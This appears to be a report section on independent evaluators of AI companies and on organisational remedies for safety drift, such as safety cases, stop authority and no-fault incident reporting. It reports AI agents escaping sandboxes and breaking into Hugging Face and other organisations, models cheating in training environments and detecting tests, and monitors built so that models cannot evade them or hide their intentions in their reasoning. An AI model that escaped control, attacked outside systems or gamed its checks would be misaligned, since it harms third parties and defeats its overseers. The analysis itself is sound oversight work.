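In each review, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. A reviewer in this position can find a weak step but is less likely to notice a danger that the company left out. METR partly addressed this by writing its own report for a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers of a redacted report usually cannot tell whether anything important to its conclusions was removed, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had removed nothing of that kind except where it said otherwise.

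On 12 September 2026, after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about AI, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work.

Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which draws on Reuters. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six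 évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works separately from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR had to negotiate for some of this. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

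METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any company's fees. But it still needs companies to grant it access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. Indirect financial ties could also develop if Anthropic's employees give some of their shares to organisations that evaluate the company.

It is too early to say whether any of this has softened METR's findings. In October, thezvi reported that METR had questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer might well reach this conclusion, but so might one that was careful not to upset the company it was reviewing. In Gujarat, these two kinds of reviewer could be distinguished by repeating the measurement.

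### Accenture, SecureBio and OpenAI's assessors

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

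The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing embedded evaluation. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

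For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should also not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people running the partnership have a lot to lose if the relationship sours.

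On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise because they did not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker commitment it had made at the White House in September.

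In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but if employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn much less from formal access to systems and documents.

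| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who decides what the auditor sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The state's audit rules | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | The state's audit rules | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Anthropic | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
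| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has fewer rights than METR |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer | The institute, within its agreements with developers |

### Government testers without a right of entry

Governments set up and fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so a developer cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome result. Their weakness is access to models. Leading companies agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not let the British institute test new models before release.

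Cooperation later improved. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024, and by the end of that year the two governments had jointly tested a new model from each company before release and published the results. But the agreements were voluntary, so a developer could refuse the next test, which still gave it some influence over the testers.

Neither body needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models openly. CAISI had an interest in the outcome because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry. This does not make the findings wrong, but it does mean that government auditors can have conflicts of interest too, as the Select Agent Program's inspectors do.

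### What is law and what is voluntary

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their new models. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have made yearly audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

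*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain some power to check their claims. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois (SB 315).

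Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. If developers can choose between certifiers, that defence gives them a reason to look for the most lenient one, as plants did in Gujarat. AB 1405, in the version the Assembly passed in 2025, would have made AI auditors register with the state and let the public report misconduct. Neither version required developers to have an audit.

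A company can control its audit even when the audit is compulsory. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit a compulsory audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and at least a third of the readings those auditors reported as within legal limits were false.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but each company chooses its own. Embedding evaluators is also voluntary. METR had begun work at Anthropic by mid-October, whereas OpenAI had only just signed its agreements in mid-November.

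Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring AI companies to obtain independent evaluations, publish safety plans or report incidents. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that the bill would have undone most of the California, Illinois and New York laws. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill so that states could set standards for evaluators. Voluntary evaluation is much more comfortable for a company if no state can make it compulsory, though a company can also reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, and the draft did contain federal rules.

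According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when the report came out. The later reviews depended on Anthropic inviting them.

### Close access or distance

One argument for having evaluators work inside a company is that many dangers appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only employees are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Some risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model. Models are also increasingly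 able to detect tests, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave otherwise.

Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept this argument. The argument is still persuasive, because much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face case, including the missing monitors and the warning that did not reach the right people, would not have shown up in a test of a finished model.

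However, working closely with a company can make evaluators less willing to challenge it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that they often deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, even though the banks had neither chosen nor paid them. One employee told him that it had taken only three weeks to see examiners being captured by the bank they supervised.

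Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since the same firms became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not apply to closer relationships such as METR's with Anthropic, where METR's team has desks. The prospect of a future job can also influence evaluators who are financially independent of the companies they assess. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but the field is so small that many evaluators must expect that they could later work for a company they assess.

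Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they share with evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but sharing a company's secrets with several evaluators creates more places from which they could be stolen.

Auditors can be chosen and paid independently of a company and still have close access to it. Bank examiners have both independent pay and close access, and auditors in Gujarat became more truthful without losing access to any plant. The hardest conflict is between access and publication, because the more an evaluator sees, the more the company will want to keep private. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer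 and report publicly whether the tests support them. Reports would then need to contain less confidential information. But as with METR's early reviews, the company would decide which claims evaluators could test.

METR's investigation of the breaches that Anthropic's models committed during testing may show how well the new arrangement works. According to a critic's list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best explained by a misconfigured test rather than by bad goals in its models, and later retreated from that claim. METR therefore has to judge a question on which its host has already taken a public position, and one answer would embarrass that host much more than the other.

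## What organisations can change to limit drift

An outside auditor can report that safety work has drifted, but the organisation's managers have to correct it. Researchers and investigators have suggested many remedies, and most of the evidence for them comes from other fields. In the table, "tested" means someone compared results with and without the remedy, or with and without the practice it would reverse. "Observed" means an organisation tried the remedy and someone recorded what happened.

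| Remedy | What it is meant to counter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards for countable work | Neglect of unmeasured work | Tested in factories, not in safety work |
| Separate jobs for measured and unmeasured work | Neglect of unmeasured work | Proposed |
| Several measures instead of one | Luck, and gaming of a single score | Proposed |
| Undisclosed or rotated tests | Rehearsal | Tested as a way to detect rehearsal in AI models |
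| Scheduled retirement of measures | Goodhart's law | Proposed |
| Power to stop work, held outside the delivery chain | Production pressure | Observed at NASA |
| Written replies to dissent | Warnings that managers explain away | Observed in single cases |
| No-fault incident reporting | Hidden incidents | Observed on a large scale in aviation |
| Safety cases | Untested assumptions and false assurance | Observed, including one serious failure |

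### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

If a bonus for one task draws effort away from another, the simplest remedy is a smaller bonus. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka, 2018) reports a test of this effect in Chinese factories. The researchers offered workers a bonus for quantity and, without telling them, hired inspectors to check quality. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically clear only among those on a flat wage. Most safety researchers are on salaries, so giving them a new bonus for countable work may be especially risky.

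Removing an incentive may not undo its effects. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fines. Researchers may likewise keep writing to raise their paper count after their institute stops using it, especially if other employers still do.

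A company could instead give the two kinds of work to different teams. One would run evaluations, and the other, with its own budget, would look for dangers nobody has thought to test for. This protects the second team's time, but a director who has to cut spending will still see that only the first team has results. It also separates people who might benefit from each other's work.

### Several measures, and some that nobody can rehearse

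Adding measures helps most when their errors have different causes. In the earlier example of 100 laboratories, a funder who chose by a heavily gamed score could expect the winner's true safety to be 1.25. If the funder averages three such scores with unrelated errors, the error variance falls from 3 to 1 and the winner's expected safety rises to 1.77. But a laboratory that rehearses for one inspection probably rehearses for the others too. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance falls only to 2 and the winner's expected safety rises only to 1.45.

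Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends using several metrics for AI but advises against combining them, because a single score can hide the fact that a model has become less safe in one respect. When separate metrics conflict, someone has to decide what to do, and managers under pressure can influence that decision more easily than they can change a pass mark.

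In his work on less flawed metrics, Manheim also suggests keeping some measures secret, choosing them after the work is done, or drawing them at random. Suppose an inspector has time to watch three of a laboratory's 12 activities. If staff know which three, they have a reason to neglect the other nine. If the inspector picks three at random on the day, all 12 carry the same expected reward, as tasks of equal importance would in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Random selection works only for activities that an inspector could watch.

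Testing models on new problems can reveal whether they were prepared for a particular benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues, compared models' scores on a popular public benchmark with their scores on a new set of problems written to match it. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both. The comparison showed that some benchmark scores were inflated, but it did not test whether keeping test problems secret leads developers to build better models.

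In AI, the model can also adapt to a measure without any person intending it. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments, it modified the design so that training would not encourage models to evade the monitor, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has similarly proposed that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

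Keeping tests secret makes it harder to hold anyone to account. A laboratory that loses its permit over a test it has never seen cannot easily challenge the result. The regulator could publish each test after using it, but would then need a new one.

### Retiring a measure on a fixed date

Issues in Science and Technology argues that every major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still works. The warning signs it lists include scores suddenly reaching the maximum, the best systems getting similar scores, test material appearing in training data, and scores rising while real-world results do not improve.

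The article treats this decay as inevitable, but the evidence doesn't go that far. The figures reported against England's waiting-time targets overstated progress, but patients' own accounts also showed improvement. A sunset clause would be useful even if only some measures decayed, because people could renew those that still worked.

A date set in advance would also make it harder for a company to time a change to suit itself. If Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had carried an expiry date agreed years earlier, replacing it just as models approached it would have looked less suspicious. However, a new measure interrupts the record of past results unless the organisation runs the old and new measures side by side for a while, which means doing the work twice.

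### Who can stop the work

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority. The authority would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

NASA gave its engineering and safety officials more independence, and in June 2006 its chief engineer and chief safety officer used it to oppose launching *Discovery* because foam might break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right. NASA flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing another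 shuttle, but that record alone could not rule out a risk of about 13% per flight.

The officials could not block the launch, but everyone knew that they objected and who had overruled them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a warning that had less effect. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and added no safeguards. The employees are anonymous, though the reporters saw messages. The article provides more direct evidence of production pressure than OpenAI's own account of the breach.

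A rule on answering dissent would need to require a written reply from someone outside the delivery chain who addresses the evidence. Requiring only that managers reply in writing would not have helped these employees much, because they did get an answer. Under a procedure of this kind at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can submit a differing opinion in writing, a panel reviews it, and a senior official issues a written decision. It is not known whether such procedures prevent accidents, but they leave a dated record of what people believed, which investigators of the Hugging Face breach largely lacked.

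OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review each major training run and that any one of them be able to veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Only the head of safety is clearly outside the chain of managers who want the run to go ahead. The veto may also lead a company to choose a less cautious head of safety, because whoever holds that post could block its plans.

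The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is further removed from product delivery. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. However, OpenAI says only that the committee "may" oversee decisions about whether protections are sufficient, so it might not consider every such decision.

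OpenAI has also made pausing the default when staff are unsure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff who receive a highest-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This reverses the situation before the *Challenger* launch, when the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to stop.

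The stop control also has to work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds, without relying on each research project to build its own switch. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who left his safety transparency job at OpenAI, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

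### Reporting incidents without punishment

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has run the scheme since 1976, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and removes names from the reports before sharing their contents. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous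 five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, so the protection evidently encourages people to use it. The system's effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, and the FAA began requiring devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

A rise in incident reports can be a good sign. Suppose a laboratory has 40 incidents in a year and staff report 25% of them, so its managers count 10. The laboratory then promises not to punish honest mistakes and fixes some of the problems it hears about. The next year it has 30 incidents and staff report 60% of them, so the count rises to 18 even though there were fewer incidents. A manager who treated the count as a target would conclude that safety had got worse, and staff would soon learn to report less.

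*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that, among eight hospital nursing teams, the better-led ones had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Amy Edmondson had expected lower rates, and attributed the result to nurses in those teams being more willing to talk about mistakes. Eight teams are too few to confirm this, and a rising count of reports can also mean that safety is getting worse. Organisations can check by comparing the count with incidents that are hard to hide, such as injuries that need hospital treatment. If minor reports rise while serious injuries stay level or fall, better reporting is the likelier explanation.

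AI companies have no equivalent of NASA's system, but disclosure has already helped them learn from one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to investigate, and that it then discovered its own models had broken into three organisations. Before the investigation, Anthropic had counted no such incidents.

The aviation system also states in advance which mistakes it will forgive. After dismissing the three safety researchers in October 2026, OpenAI said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But OpenAI's staff must trust their employer to judge what counts as good faith, while pilots send their reports to an agency that cannot discipline them.

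### Nimrod's safety case and OpenAI's proposal

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, made by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that an AI evaluation is safe to run might depend on two others: that the model cannot leave its sandbox, and that a monitor would raise the alarm if it did. Readers can then ask what supports each claim and what would happen if it were false. Writing a safety case might have revealed that OpenAI was relying on the sandbox alone in July 2026.

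*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release, and recommends safety cases as one way to do this.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

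Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod accident, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to prevent it. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed it over with more than 40% of the hazards still open and over 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed BAE's work without having read its reports. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had shifted managers' attention from airworthiness to budgets. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

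OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Aviation's own safety cases have not always been rigorous, as the Nimrod's showed.

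Parts of the proposal would address the problems with the Nimrod safety case. That safety case relied on past flights, whereas OpenAI wants teams to attack their sandboxes repeatedly with the models they are training. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did, which would make it easier to check a safety case against events. But the reviewers would all be senior OpenAI staff, and QinetiQ's example suggests that a reviewer's signature means little unless someone checks that the reviewer read the evidence. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

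OpenAI also wants managers' performance reviews to cover their safety cases and how they respond to incidents, according to IT之家. This would reward safety work that managers would otherwise neglect under pressure to deliver. However, a manager could earn the same credit for a safety case that is polished but weak, or avoid blame by describing an incident as minor.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal would be a great advance if OpenAI fully carried it out. By November, OpenAI said that safety cases and its other new requirements were slowing its releases. Paperwork alone can cause delays, so a safety case that led someone to cancel or redesign a run would be a better sign that the requirements are working.

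### The Pentagon's reforms after Dugway

The Pentagon stopped producing and shipping killed anthrax in 2015, after learning that Dugway had sent out live spores for years. During the roughly two-year ban, the Army took charge of biosafety across the Pentagon's laboratories, which had had no central oversight. It set up an office to manage the work, introduced new quality controls and commissioned studies of how to kill anthrax reliably.

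By March 2018, the Pentagon had completed 18 Army recommendations, including seven of the 12 it considered high priority. GAO found that the new office tracked deadlines and reported progress at quarterly meetings. Officials said they had focused on making the changes and had not yet decided how to judge whether they worked. GAO pointed to a tracking system for US nuclear forces, which also deal with rare and severe risks. That system recorded the original problem and how to measure success, as well as each deadline.

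The failure at Dugway could be measured directly by running the CDC's newer test on new batches to see whether a smaller share contained live spores than before.

GAO also criticised the Army's attempt to separate testing from research. In 2016 the Army moved responsibility for Dugway's testing work to a centre in Maryland, but the agreement did not distinguish the two missions or include guidelines on conflicts of interest. The office had no long-term strategy, and the Pentagon had not finished a study of its laboratories that was due in February 2017. The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

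Some laboratory staff told GAO that communication had improved, while others worried that administrative requirements were making their work less efficient. GAO did not check these views, and its sample was not designed to represent all staff.

### Did the pauses of 2026 make anything safer?

AI companies paused or slowed some of their work several times in 2026. In most cases, they have described what they did during the pause more clearly than what improved afterwards.

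| Company and time | What stopped | What the company did | Evidence of a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of environments | Indirect, from an experiment |
| OpenAI, by 20 July | Staff use of a long-running model | Built new tests from the model's failures | OpenAI reports safer behaviour in use |
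| OpenAI, after the July breach | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | Strengthened isolation and widened monitoring | Faster detection in September |
| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training for several weeks | Added monitors that block escape attempts | None so far |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Worked on safety and security | None so far |

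Detection times are the closest thing to a measured outcome. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company took about a week to connect them to the attack. In September its new monitors flagged another model's escape onto the internet within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is better evidence than OpenAI's claim that the monitors would have caught the July breach early, because nobody had designed them with the September incident in mind. But it is only one case, reported by OpenAI itself, and quicker detection does not mean escapes are rarer.

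OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that when a model did better on tests drawn from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. The company published this on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. The attack came from a different activity, so it does not contradict the claim, but improvements in one part of a company may leave another part exposed.

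In the most informative experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports removing such environments, which was one purpose of the April freeze. It does not show how much the freeze helped, because a model trained on 80 bad environments is an extreme case.

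In April, Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the move together with the company's response to the July incidents, but Fortune (2026) noted that the move had started well before them.

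Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reports that it cut the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These changes probably reduced real hazards. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, during which its models had broken into other organisations. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to those breaches, so they aren't evidence that the engineers' work failed, but they show that teams can meet their exit criteria while a serious hazard remains outside them.

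### What the remedies cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said its pause had hurt its competitive position and complained that it could not tell whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

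Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI has proposed limits on AI ability for every developer, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore encourage developers to make models more capable in ways that perplexity does not capture.

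Other remedies duplicate work. Two teams may examine the same model, or a laboratory may have to satisfy both an old inspection system and its replacement. Some also make responsibility less clear. Issues in Science and Technology recommends relying less on fixed numbers and more on regular reviews of who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Such reviews can reveal things that a number misses, but if a review goes badly, managers can dispute what it found. Keeping a few fixed limits alongside the reviews would make that harder.

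Remedies can also create bad incentives. A team that wants to return to its old work has a reason to interpret its exit criteria generously. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar weakness, because calling an alert a false alarm is the only way to avoid a pause. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also have someone with no stake in the training run recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings.
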